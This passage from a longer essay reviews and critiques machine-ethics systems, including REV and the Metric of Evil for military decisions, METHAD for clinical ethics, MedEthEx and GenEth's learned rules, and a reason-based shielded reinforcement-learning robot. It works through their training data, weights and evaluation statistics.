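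To choose the principles, Reed and colleagues compared four sources. Two were the lists by Ross and by Beauchamp and Childress. The other two were the United States Law of Armed Conflict and just war theory, a long tradition of thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight, which the developers took from the Catechism of the Catholic Church. A principle earned one point for appearing in Ross's list, one for the medical list and two for each military source. Those with at least four of the six possible points went into the model:

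- Civilian non-maleficence (6 points): avoid harming civilians, especially on purpose.
- Proportionality (5 points): do not cause damage far in excess of the aggression that prompted the action.
- Necessity (4 points): act only if the action is militarily necessary and peaceful means have failed.
- Prospect of success (4 points): do not inflict harm for a lost cause.

Counting appearances is a rough way to choose moral principles. Proper authority, the requirement that only a legitimate ruler may order military action, scored three points and was excluded. It would have passed if the developers had also counted it under just war theory, since most versions of the theory include it. The developers also had to match principles loosely across such different lists, treating a patient's autonomy as the medical counterpart of a sovereign's authority to use force.

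Four principles form six pairs, and Reed and colleagues wrote one scenario for each pair. In each scenario, the two actions violate different principles of the pair, and the remaining two principles are involved as little as possible. The developers based the scenarios on real events, such as the American submarine blockade of Japan in 1945 and the sinking of the *General Belgrano* in the Falklands War. They named the countries after randomly chosen colours, leaving out red and blue because of their associations.

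In the second scenario, troops from Purple have crossed a disputed border and occupied a village in Green. Green can retake the village with a ground assault, which would cause about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties. Or it can bomb a large base inside Purple that supplies the occupying troops. Purple has already evacuated the civilians near the base, but the strike would cause about 5,000 military casualties, damage ten historical landmarks and escalate a conflict between two nuclear powers. The assault violates civilian non-maleficence, and the air strike violates proportionality.

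Respondents to an online survey rated which of two actions was ethically preferable, on a five-point scale from clearly one to clearly the other, with "neither" in the middle. Of the 141 respondents, 51 reported military training or experience, 35 reported a background in the humanities or a related field such as counselling, and 55 reported neither. The developers had contacted more than 1,000 people directly, so those who took part may not be typical of either profession.

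A program then searched for the weights that agreed best with the 86 experts. It tried all 625 combinations of five values for each weight, then about 100 small random variations on the best one. The resulting weights were 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for prospect of success.

To apply them to the border scenario, let A be the ground assault and B the air strike, and score a principle 1 if the action violates it and 0 if it does not:

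Δ*V* = (0 − 1) × 1.00 + (1 − 0) × 0.25 = −0.75

The total is negative, so B is the lesser violation and the corrected rule recommends the air strike, whereas the rule as printed would recommend the assault on the village.

### How well REV matches the experts

Reed and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called gamma. It is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total:

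γ = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

Two people agree if they prefer the same action, however strongly, or if neither has a preference. Since γ runs from −1 to 1, the last column of the table gives the share of answers that match as (1 + γ)/2.

| Who or what answered | γ against the experts | Share of expert answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| REV with fitted weights | −0.065 | 47% |
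| Metric of Evil, refitted | −0.244 | 38% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 38% |
| All experts | −0.252 | 37% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36% |
| REV with civilian harm only | −0.378 | 31% |
| REV with equal weights | −0.644 | 18% |

Reed and colleagues correctly conclude that REV agrees with experts better than the experts agree with one another, and the table shows why. When all weights are equal, the two violations in each scenario cancel out and the model answers "neither" every time. Its 18% agreement with the experts is therefore the share of expert answers that preferred neither action. (This assumes that violations score 0 or 1, which the article does not state. The random answers support the assumption, because someone picking blindly from the five options would match 36% of the experts if 18% of them had chosen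 "neither".) On average, then, about 47% of expert answers favoured the action REV recommended, 35% favoured the other and 18% favoured neither. Two experts drawn at random would agree only about 38% of the time. REV does better because it consistently gives the more popular answer, which anyone who had seen the survey results could also do.

The developers also tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to fit it, so the 47% does not measure how well it would do on new ones. Their significance tests are less informative than they look, because they split the same 86 experts in half at random 1,000 times and treated each split as a new observation. With enough splits, almost any difference becomes significant. The developers used this method to conclude that experts outperform non-experts, but the difference was less than half a percentage point.

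A more serious limit is that the survey can show only the order of the four principles, not how far apart their weights are. Each scenario sets two principles against each other, so the model's answer depends only on which has the larger weight. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would have produced the same six answers as the published ones.

The distances between the weights matter when an action breaks several principles. Suppose that one action harms civilians, while the alternative is unnecessary, disproportionate and unlikely to succeed. With the published weights, the alternative scores 0.65 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.90, against 1.00 for harming civilians, and the model recommends the alternative. With the nearly equal weights, the alternative scores 2.94 and the model recommends harming the civilians. The survey gives no reason to prefer either set of weights. A real commander is more likely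 to face a choice like this than a simple conflict between two principles.

The weight of zero for prospect of success shows only that the principle ranked last, since any weight below 0.25 would have fitted equally well. It doesn't establish that experts disregard a principle that both military sources require, which is what puzzled Reed and colleagues.

### Why civilian harm swamped the earlier model

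REV grew out of an earlier project for the US Army, the Metric of Evil, which scored consequences instead of principles. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, give its central formula:

*E* = Σ *n*^*D* × *m*^*F* × *w*

The sum runs over 27 kinds of harm, including deaths, refugees, ruined cultural sites and broken treaties. For each kind, *n* is the amount of harm, *m* measures how far the harm was intended or foreseen, and *w* is its weight. The exponent *D* controls how much each additional unit of harm adds, and *F* does the same for intention. The action with the smaller *E* is the lesser evil.

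The developers fitted the model to expert judgements of historical episodes such as the Warsaw Uprising and the Bay of Pigs invasion. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Metric of Evil* page, there were four scenarios and 50 human raters, and the best version agreed with the experts about as well as people did. But civilian casualties dominated the formula. In one of the two optimal sets of weights that Reed and Jones report, civilian deaths receive 90% of the total weight, while soldiers' deaths, ruined utilities and violations of international law receive none. In the same set, *D* is 0.5, so the model takes the square root of the number of deaths, and the first death adds as much evil as the next three together. Reed and colleagues concluded that the experts had apparently considered little more than whether an action was meant to cause civilian casualties.

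They blamed the list of inputs, which included deaths but not the reasons people fight. One participant asked how many casualties the defence of capitalism, democracy or communism would justify. The criticism is fair, though the data probably contributed too. Four scenarios are too few to determine 27 weights, and if civilian deaths happened to separate the better action from the worse one in most of them, the fitting could put nearly all the weight on that one harm. The lopsided set of weights also gives wounded civilians zero and captured civilians 7%, which looks more like an accident of fitting than anyone's moral view.

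REV replaced the long list with four principles, and Reed and colleagues report that none of them, not even the protection of civilians, completely overshadowed the others. This is partly due to the survey's design. In three of the six scenarios, neither action violates civilian non-maleficence, so the choice depended on the other principles. The new scenarios also reduced the dominance of civilian harm in the old Metric of Evil, which counts only consequences. When the developers refitted it to the new survey, civilian casualties fell to 51% of the score, and the destruction of one's own side's utilities rose to about 40%.

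If violations score 0 or 1, civilian harm still dominates within REV, because its weight exceeds the other three combined and it therefore wins all three scenarios in which it appears. The experts were much more divided. The version of REV that considers only civilian harm matched 31% of their answers overall. If "neither" was equally common in all the scenarios, about 44% of experts chose to spare civilians in those three and 38% chose the opposite. So the claim that civilian harm does not override everything is true of the people surveyed, but this is lost in the formula, which turns a narrow lead into a fixed priority.

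Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a principle's importance may vary with the situation. Self-defence, for instance, might outrank justice in one case but not in another. Ross would have agreed. However, fitting separate weights for every type of situation would need far more data. The developers also worry that someone could adjust the weights to justify an action already chosen. Because the formula is so short, such tampering is easy to do and to spot.

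### METHAD's network of concepts

A plain sum has no natural way to let one fact change how much another counts. Hospital ethics committees often need this, because a patient's stated wishes should count for more if he understands his situation. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, therefore built METHAD as a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named concepts joined by weighted causal links. "Fuzzy" means that a concept can hold to some degree, such as 0.7, instead of being only true or false.

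METHAD's user answers 20 questions about a proposed treatment. Some cover the patient's present health, what would happen without the treatment, how much the treatment might lengthen or improve his life, what harm it might do, and how likely each effect is. The patient can indicate on a sliding scale whether he cares more about the length or the quality of his life, and can state how much risk he accepts. The remaining questions concern autonomy. Doctors usually judge a patient either able or unable to decide, but METHAD adds two intermediate levels, which its developers describe as experimental.

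For Hans, who is in a coma, the doctor would enter that he cannot decide for himself. She would then rate how well any advance directive fits his situation or, failing that, how well his daughter knows his wishes. If nobody knew what he wanted, the recommendation should rest on the expected benefits and harms alone.

The network has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, others for the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and one for the recommendation. Twenty answers, three principles and a recommendation would make 24 nodes, so the software presumably combines some of the answers first. The ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which to connect. A positive link means that more of one concept produces more of another, as when a greater capacity to decide raises the value of autonomy. A negative link means that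 more of one concept produces less of another.

Meier and colleagues describe the calculation in words, which correspond to the standard formula for such maps:

new value of node *i* = *f*(Σ *w*(*j*→*i*) × current value of node *j*)

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

Each node multiplies the values of the nodes that influence it by the weights of their links and adds up the results. The S-shaped function *f* converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A large negative total becomes nearly 0, a total of zero becomes 0.5, and a large positive total becomes nearly 1. The newborn surgery model uses the same curve to turn a score into a probability, but METHAD's output is a degree of support for the treatment, from strong opposition near 0 to strong approval near 1. The program updates all the nodes repeatedly until their values settle, because a change in one node takes several steps to spread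 through the network.

Everything in this design is a matter of degree, even what its developers consider close to absolute. Meier and colleagues write that doctors should normally follow a valid advance directive unconditionally. In the network, however, a directive is one weighted influence among others, and training has to make it strong enough that the network normally follows it.

The developers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to set the weights. It starts with a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of weights. The program tests every guess on the training cases and keeps those whose recommendations come closest to people's answers. It combines these to produce a new generation and occasionally changes some weights at random. The process stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve. The search can produce weights that make no moral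 sense, so someone has to inspect the result.

### Where METHAD's answers came from

Pathologists label the images that a tumour detector learns from, and a biopsy can show whether they were right, but no comparable test exists for ethical judgements. Meier and colleagues rejected court rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and opinion surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a clinical case. They settled on cases of the kind that hospital ethics committees discuss. To avoid copying the habits of their own hospital, they took the cases from seven collections published between 1989 and 2017.

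Many of the collections suggest an answer. Where a collection did not, the team's ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide. The labels therefore mix textbook opinion with informed guesses, some of them from the institute that built the system. High agreement with these labels would show that METHAD reproduces their outlook, which may or may not be right.

The developers also added variants of the cases, changing one fact at a time, so that the program could learn which facts made a difference. They then trained on two thirds of the cases and tested on the remaining third, using three different splits. They trained ten models on each split because a genetic algorithm can end up with different weights on each run. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval of the treatment.

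On average, the models agreed with the human answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of held-out cases. The results varied widely by type of case:

| Type of case | Number | Agreement in training | Agreement on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
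| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Requests for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The mental health figure means little because each split left only one such case for testing. The 60% agreement on futile treatment is more worrying, since chance would give 50% and these disputes are common in intensive care. METHAD did better, at 83%, in the category that includes the decision Hans's doctors face, although that figure rests on 14 cases.

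The gap between 92% and 75% is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training cases that do not apply to other cases. Each split left about 46 original cases from which to set the weights of 54 connections. The Amsterdam life-support model, by comparison, estimated 26 parameters from 900 choices. Adding variants helps less than adding new cases would, because a variant repeats most of the facts of the original. The article does not report whether variants of one case could fall on both sides of a split, which would make the test too easy, or in what share of cases the human answer was to treat. If that share was 65%, a program that always recommended treatment would score 65%, and METHAD's 75% would be a modest improvement.

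Agreement is a crude measure because it ignores the distance between answers. If the ethicists answer 0.6 and METHAD's output is 0.45, the case counts as an error even though the two nearly coincide. If the ethicists answer 1.0 and METHAD's output is 0.55, the case counts as correct, even though the ethicists were certain and METHAD's output was near the midpoint. The average distance between the outputs and the human answers was 0.11 in training and 0.23 on held-out cases.

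### When a competent patient refuses

METHAD's clearest failure involved patients who understand their situation and refuse a treatment that would greatly benefit them. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion. Most ethicists hold that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die. METHAD's support for treating these patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the human answer.

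In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) reports that ChatGPT mishandled the same kind of refusal, and he traces METHAD's error to its training cases. Patients usually want treatments with large benefits and small risks, so beneficence and autonomy supported the same decision in the great majority of cases, and few cases showed what should happen when they conflicted. The designers of the Amsterdam vignettes avoided a similar problem by keeping their criteria uncorrelated, but METHAD's developers used published cases and could not do this.

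A small invented network shows how the error arises. It is much simpler than METHAD and its numbers are made up. One input runs from −1, for a treatment that would do serious harm, to +1, for one that would do great good. The other runs from −1, for a competent patient who refuses, to +1, for one who asks for the treatment, and is 0 if the patient cannot decide and nobody knows her wishes. Each input feeds one principle through a link with a weight of 3. Beneficence is then *f*(3) = 0.95 for a helpful treatment and *f*(−3) = 0.05 for a harmful one. Autonomy is 0.95 if the patient asks, 0.05 if she refuses and 0.5 if her wishes are unknown. The recommendation is

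*f*(*w*₁ × beneficence + *w*₂ × autonomy − *c*)

where *c* is a constant that sets how much support the network needs before it recommends treatment. The table compares three versions.

| Case | Right answer | Version 1: *w*₁ = 6, *w*₂ = 2, *c* = 4 | Version 2: *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = 6, *c* = 4 | Version 3: *w*₁ = 6, *w*₂ = 6, *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, patient asks | Treat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
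| Harmful, patient refuses | Do not treat | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Helpful, wishes unknown | Treat | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Harmful, wishes unknown | Do not treat | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Helpful, patient refuses | Do not treat | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Harmful, patient asks | Do not treat | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of case, versions 1 and 2 give identical answers, so the training cannot distinguish the effect of benefit from that of the patient's wishes. Adding patients whose wishes are unknown changes this, because only benefit can decide their cases. Version 1 comes closest to the right answers for these patients, so the search will favour it. But when a competent patient refuses a helpful treatment, version 1 computes 6 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 − 4 = 1.8, and *f*(1.8) is 0.86, a firm recommendation to treat her against her will.

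Meier and colleagues corrected METHAD by adding variants of cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. In one of their published examples, METHAD's support for a life-saving treatment rises sharply because of the expected benefit, then falls to below 0.5 as the patient's refusal takes effect.

The invented network suggests that such a repair can introduce new errors. Version 2 gives autonomy more weight and respects the refusal, but it also recommends a harmful treatment whenever a competent patient asks for one. Patients have a strong right to refuse treatment but a much weaker claim to demand it. Version 3 reflects this difference by raising both the weight of autonomy and the amount of support required, so a treatment generally has to be both helpful and acceptable to the patient. A program would find version 3 only if its training cases included unreasonable requests as well as refusals.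 This kind of trade-off may have contributed to METHAD's poor results on futile treatment, but nine cases are too few to tell.

The failure could have occurred despite the 92% agreement on held-out refusals. Meier and colleagues do not state whether they calculated that figure before or after adding the new variants. The average error for refusals in that test was 0.18, well below the 0.3 to 0.6 they describe, which suggests that the table shows the corrected version. However, the old version could also have scored quite well by this measure, because a case counted as agreement even when the human answer was 0 and METHAD gave 0.4, which is a large error.

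The developers caught this mistake because almost everyone in medical ethics knows the right answer. They could have built it in as a fixed rule that no benefit outweighs a competent patient's refusal. Where ethicists are less certain, as with a confused patient who resists a helpful treatment, a gap in the training cases could produce the same kind of error and nobody would recognise it.

### Why METHAD leaves out justice

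METHAD uses three of the four principles of principlism and leaves out justice, which requires a fair distribution of medical resources. Beauchamp and Childress designed the four principles so that doctors could agree on cases without first settling which moral theory is true. Meier and colleagues found that this does not work for justice, because people who accept the principle still disagree about what a fair distribution is. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, egalitarians want equal access, libertarians emphasise free choice, and communitarians put the welfare of the community first.

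Health systems reflect these differences. Britain's National Health Service offers care to everyone and allocates much of it by cost-effectiveness, measuring both the length and quality of life a treatment provides. The United States has traditionally expected citizens to arrange their own health coverage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries published noticeably different guidelines for allocating intensive care beds. Any weight for justice would have committed METHAD to one side of a political dispute, and even people who agreed on a theory of justice could calculate fairness in several ways. The developers therefore limited METHAD to assessing what is right for the individual patient, and left questions such as whether a treatment costs too much to the user.

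This is a reasonable choice for a pilot, and a hospital could accept it when discussing a single patient who has a bed. But it rules out some of the decisions for which people most want help. METHAD could advise whether a kidney transplant would be good for a particular patient, but not which of two patients should receive the kidney. And if Hans's treatment offers a small benefit while another patient urgently needs his bed, METHAD will make the same recommendation as it would if the ward were half empty.

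Other gaps are narrower. METHAD considers only whether to carry out or continue a treatment, whereas people consult clinical ethicists about many other questions. Meier and colleagues also advise against using METHAD for problems that need approaches other than principlism, such as close comparison with earlier cases or attention to the patient's life story.

### Later tests and use

Neither system seems to have progressed much beyond its first publication. The published literature shows no sign that anyone has tested REV on new scenarios or that commanders have used it. Its developers proposed trying the method in law and medicine. They also proposed writing scenarios with more than two actions, after one respondent complained of often seeing much better options than those offered. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes how to set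 such weights as a largely open problem for automated military simulations, and proposes that commanders personally assess any principle that nobody can design a measure for.

METHAD attracted far more attention. Meier, Hein and colleagues list more than two dozen published commentaries on their project website, *METHAD*, but the database they describe there still has only 69 cases, and they estimate that a robust version would need hundreds more. The Technical University of Munich's *METHAD* page records the project as finished and lists articles but no clinical trial. A technical companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), suggests informal guidance and teaching as possible uses. In 2026, Meier still thought that clinical use would require much higher agreement than 75%, and that people should make the real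 decisions for now.

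## Learning the rules themselves from judged cases

METHAD at first let a large benefit outweigh a competent patient's refusal. MedEthEx, an older program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), learned a rule that prevents this. The programs developed by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, produce a short list of conditions that an ethicist can read and dispute.

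The team's first program, Jeremy, was utilitarian. It multiplied each person's pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood and added up the results. The team abandoned utilitarianism for Ross's prima facie duties because it can permit violating one person's rights if that produces a greater total. Ross settled conflicts between duties by judgement, but the team thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They hoped instead to extract a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists already agree.

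### A rule for refused treatment

MedEthEx handles a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and the clinician can only accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a whole-number score for non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the clinician believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if she does not. A fully autonomous refusal requires sufficient understanding of the situation and sufficient freedom from outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and from internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

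Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them. The table lists the scores in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him; long-standing religious belief | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
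| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a passing virus; a false rumour that it is unsafe | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, fairly free of pain; he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again |
| Simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face; depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again |

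The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. For the antibiotic, accepting minus trying again gives (−4, −4, 3). This is a positive example, and swapping the actions gives a negative one, (4, 4, −3). Inductive logic programming, the learning technique that MedEthEx uses, searches for logical conditions that are true of every positive example and of no negative one. From the four cases it found this rule, in which Δ is the score of action A minus the score of action B. Prefer A to B if at least one line holds:

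1. Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

In words, a clinician should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise she should accept it.

For example, suppose a woman refuses the antibiotic for the deadly infection because she is in severe pain and wants everyone to leave her alone. She is competent, but her pain makes the decision less than fully autonomous. Trying again scores (2, 2, −1) and accepting scores (−2, −2, 1), so the differences in favour of trying again are (4, 4, −2). Line 3 holds, because 4 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2. The differences in favour of accepting are (−4, −4, 2), which satisfy none of the lines, so the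 clinician should try again.

Now suppose she refuses for religious reasons instead. Accepting her refusal scores 2 on autonomy, and the differences in favour of trying again become (4, 4, −3). Lines 3 and 4 fail because −3 is below −2. The differences in favour of accepting are (−4, −4, 3), and line 1 holds whatever the first two numbers are. The clinician should therefore accept the refusal, although the woman will probably die.

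### What four cases can and cannot establish

Anderson and Armen's team chose rules because they thought a weighted sum could not express how the duties interact. Two of their cases support this. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2*a* + 2*b* > 2*c*, and therefore 4*a* + 4*b* > 4*c*. The religious refusal requires 4*a* + 4*b* < 3*c*. No weights satisfy both if *c* is positive.

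However, this depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the learned rule's answer in all 18 cases. A weighted sum can therefore protect refusals if its designers score them highly enough. The rule's advantage is that the protection is visible in line 1, whereas in the sum it depends on the size of every other number.

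The four training cases do not establish Anderson and colleagues' further claim that the rule supports Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help. They argue this because the rule lets any harm justify a challenge, but requires a loss of benefit to be large. A rule that treats the two duties alike would fit the four cases equally well: try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the harm and benefit scores for trying again add up to at least 2. The two rules give different answers for a patient who would suffer some harm but lose no quality of life, and none of the training cases describes such a patient. The program chose the asymmetric rule because its search favours conditions that restrict as few duties as possible. The asymmetry may well match expert opinion, since the team counts the learned rule's answers to the 14 cases it was not trained on as correct.

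### GenEth

MedEthEx started with its duties already chosen. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) instead builds its list of duties through dialogue with ethicists. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and says which action is better. The program then infers a duty to maximise each feature present in the better action and a duty to minimise each feature present in the worse one.

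One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave her alone. The ethicist names three features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The program begins with a rule that accepts everything, then raises the minimum for each duty until the rule excludes the negative example. Requiring Δautonomy ≥ −1 is enough here. In the second case, the driver weaves in and out of her lane for no reason, and the car should take over. The old rule gets this wrong, so the program tightens it and adds an alternative. The new rule prefers an action if Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or if Δlane ≥ 1.

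The third driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger, so the ethicist adds two features: keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. After six cases, the rule has five alternatives. Anderson and Anderson summarise them as staying in lane, avoiding collisions and harm, and preventing speeding unless it may save a life.

The rule matches all six cases but can contradict itself on a seventh. Suppose a driver leaves her lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer her back. Under one of the rule's alternative conditions, any action that is better at staying in lane is preferable, so the car should take control, but under another, any action that is better at preventing harm is preferable, so it should not. The program guarantees consistency only with its training cases. To repair the rule, someone would have to think of this case and add it.

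### The Ethical Turing Test

To test their rules, Anderson and Anderson adapted Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can think. In their Ethical Turing Test, ethicists and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if enough of its answers match the ethicists'. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, of which 123 (88%) matched the program's. A majority agreed with the program on each question, and all five agreed with it on 17.

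The test was easier than this suggests. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had trained on. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The ethicist who agreed least often did so on 75% of the questions.

The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons first developed the method. The Andersons respond that people are less likely to use a machine in such a sensitive domain. That is a reasonable defence of GenEth for robots and cars, but it weakens the case for using the method in hospitals. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists later work on explanation and public opinion but no clinical trial.

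### Whose intuitions?

The method can be no better than the judgements it starts from. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim object that intuitions are not arguments, and that experiments show that irrelevant details of a situation influence them. They add that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence is indirect, since the review they cite examines whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not whether those beliefs are right. They also argue that a method based on consensus is useless where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such cases, but a machine may have to act in one anyway, and doing nothing is also a choice.

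Hooker and Kim also object to how the system scores autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which pleases the media and raises the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to condemn the plan. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. The value of her autonomy should not depend on how many people would profit from violating it. This is a good argument against adding up scores, but the learned rules don't do that. Under line 1 of MedEthEx's rule, no amount of benefit can override a fully autonomous refusal.

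Their second example is harder to answer. A system reminds a patient to take a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, and she declines. The Andersons say the system should not notify its overseer, because that would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying the overseer doesn't interfere with anything she has decided to do, even if she would prefer that nobody knew. In their view, it would violate her autonomy only if it led the institution to withdraw privileges she planned to use, without her informed consent. Their definition may be too narrow, since a patient can reasonably object when a machine reports her private choices. But if the Andersons are wrong here, the error is in the scores, and training a program on those scores cannot reveal it.

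Hooker and Kim would rather derive rules from consistency tests, such as whether a person's reasons for an action would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. People would still have to state the reasons and judge what it is rational to believe.

The Andersons defend their starting point in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Michael Anderson argues that ethics has experts, as any academic discipline does, and that most people's intuitive decisions are partial and inconsistent. He also thinks deep learning has little to offer because it needs far more data than is available in ethics. In the *GenEth* article, they add that people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. When ethicists disagree, the program can show whether they see different features, see the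 same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

This is a fair argument for beginning with easy questions, but it is less useful to Hans's doctors. Susan Anderson says in the interview that ethicists disagree about how to weigh the factors in life-and-death decisions, and that humans should make those decisions. She accepts a role for public opinion on driverless cars, partly because people would still set the rules.

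### Ranking reasons instead of scoring duties

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that learns which moral reasons matter and which take priority, without scoring any of them. The system is designed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions best achieve its goal. Other researchers have added moral rewards, which requires someone to decide how many points a rescue is worth compared with a delivery. Baum and colleagues instead keep moral reasons separate from the rewards.

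In their example, a robot must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person in. Sometimes one person is drowning while another stands on the bridge, blocking the robot's way to the rescue.

The robot reasons with a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. A default rule has the form X → Y, meaning that the fact X is a reason to do Y, though a stronger reason may defeat it. A default theory combines three things:

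⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩

*W* is the set of known facts, *D* is the set of default rules, and < ranks some rules below others. The robot needs two rules:

δ₁: someone is on the bridge → wait

δ₂: someone is drowning → rescue them

A rule is triggered when its fact is present. It is conflicted if its conclusion contradicts the conclusions of the rules the robot has accepted, and defeated if a triggered, higher-ranked rule contradicts it. A rule is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. The robot looks for a stable set of rules, which is one where accepting exactly those rules makes exactly those rules binding.

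If someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, the stable set is {δ₁} and the robot waits. If there are people both on the bridge and in the water, and the robot can both wait and rescue, it accepts both rules. If it cannot do both, *W* also includes the fact that waiting and rescuing are incompatible. With the ranking δ₁ < δ₂, the duty to rescue then defeats the duty to wait. Without a ranking, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both stable, and the robot picks one at random.

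The robot's choice then determines its shield, a filter that allows only actions that could be a first step towards fulfilling the accepted duties. If the robot chooses waiting, the shield allows it to move left, right or up, stay still, or try to pull someone out of adjacent water, but blocks the step down towards the bridge. The robot can pursue its delivery only with the allowed actions.

A "moral judge", either a person or a program, watches for violations. After this choice, the judge might report that the robot should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, then ranks the rule above every other rule it was following at the time. The robot starts with no rules, and at most three corrections would teach it both duties and their order.

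### What the prototype showed

The 2024 article presents a design without tests. For the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first prototype and tried it in a small simulated grid. One to three bridges join two shores, and a handful of people stand still or follow fixed paths. The robot gets information about whether someone is on a bridge or in the water directly from the simulation.

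Dargasz trained separate neural networks to deliver the package, rescue people and predict which move would push someone off a bridge. The rescue network takes over when the robot infers a duty to rescue. If the robot's only duty is not to push anyone, the delivery network stays in control and the shield filters its moves. The shield assumes that at most one move is dangerous at any moment. It also does not look ahead, so the robot may walk up to a person before stopping.

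According to Dargasz, initial tests showed that the robot could learn the reasons from feedback and act on the duties it inferred. The tests are evidence that the learning procedure works for two facts and two duties, but not that the robot's morals are sound, because the program that judged the robot already contained the rules and ranking it was supposed to learn.

The ranking is open to dispute. The judge taught the robot to put rescuing before not pushing, so it may knock one person into the water to reach another. That reverses Ross's usual order. Dargasz acknowledges that intuitions about the dilemma depend on how likely the collision is, how much harm it would do and whether the rescue could wait. The prototype uses a fixed ranking that does not account for any of these, although Horty's framework allows rankings that change with the circumstances.

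### Data, contradictions and unfamiliar cases

Both methods need far fewer judgements than the 900 choices behind the Amsterdam life-support model, but each judgement must contain more information. The Andersons' ethicists must score every duty for both actions, while Baum and colleagues' judge only has to name a duty and a reason, as people naturally do when they criticise one another. However, designers must also list the relevant facts and work out which actions fulfil each duty, and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of duties. Ross's seven duties form 21 pairs. The robot also learns only after it has done something wrong. That is harmless in a simulation, but a hospital would have to collect the corrections from constructed cases.

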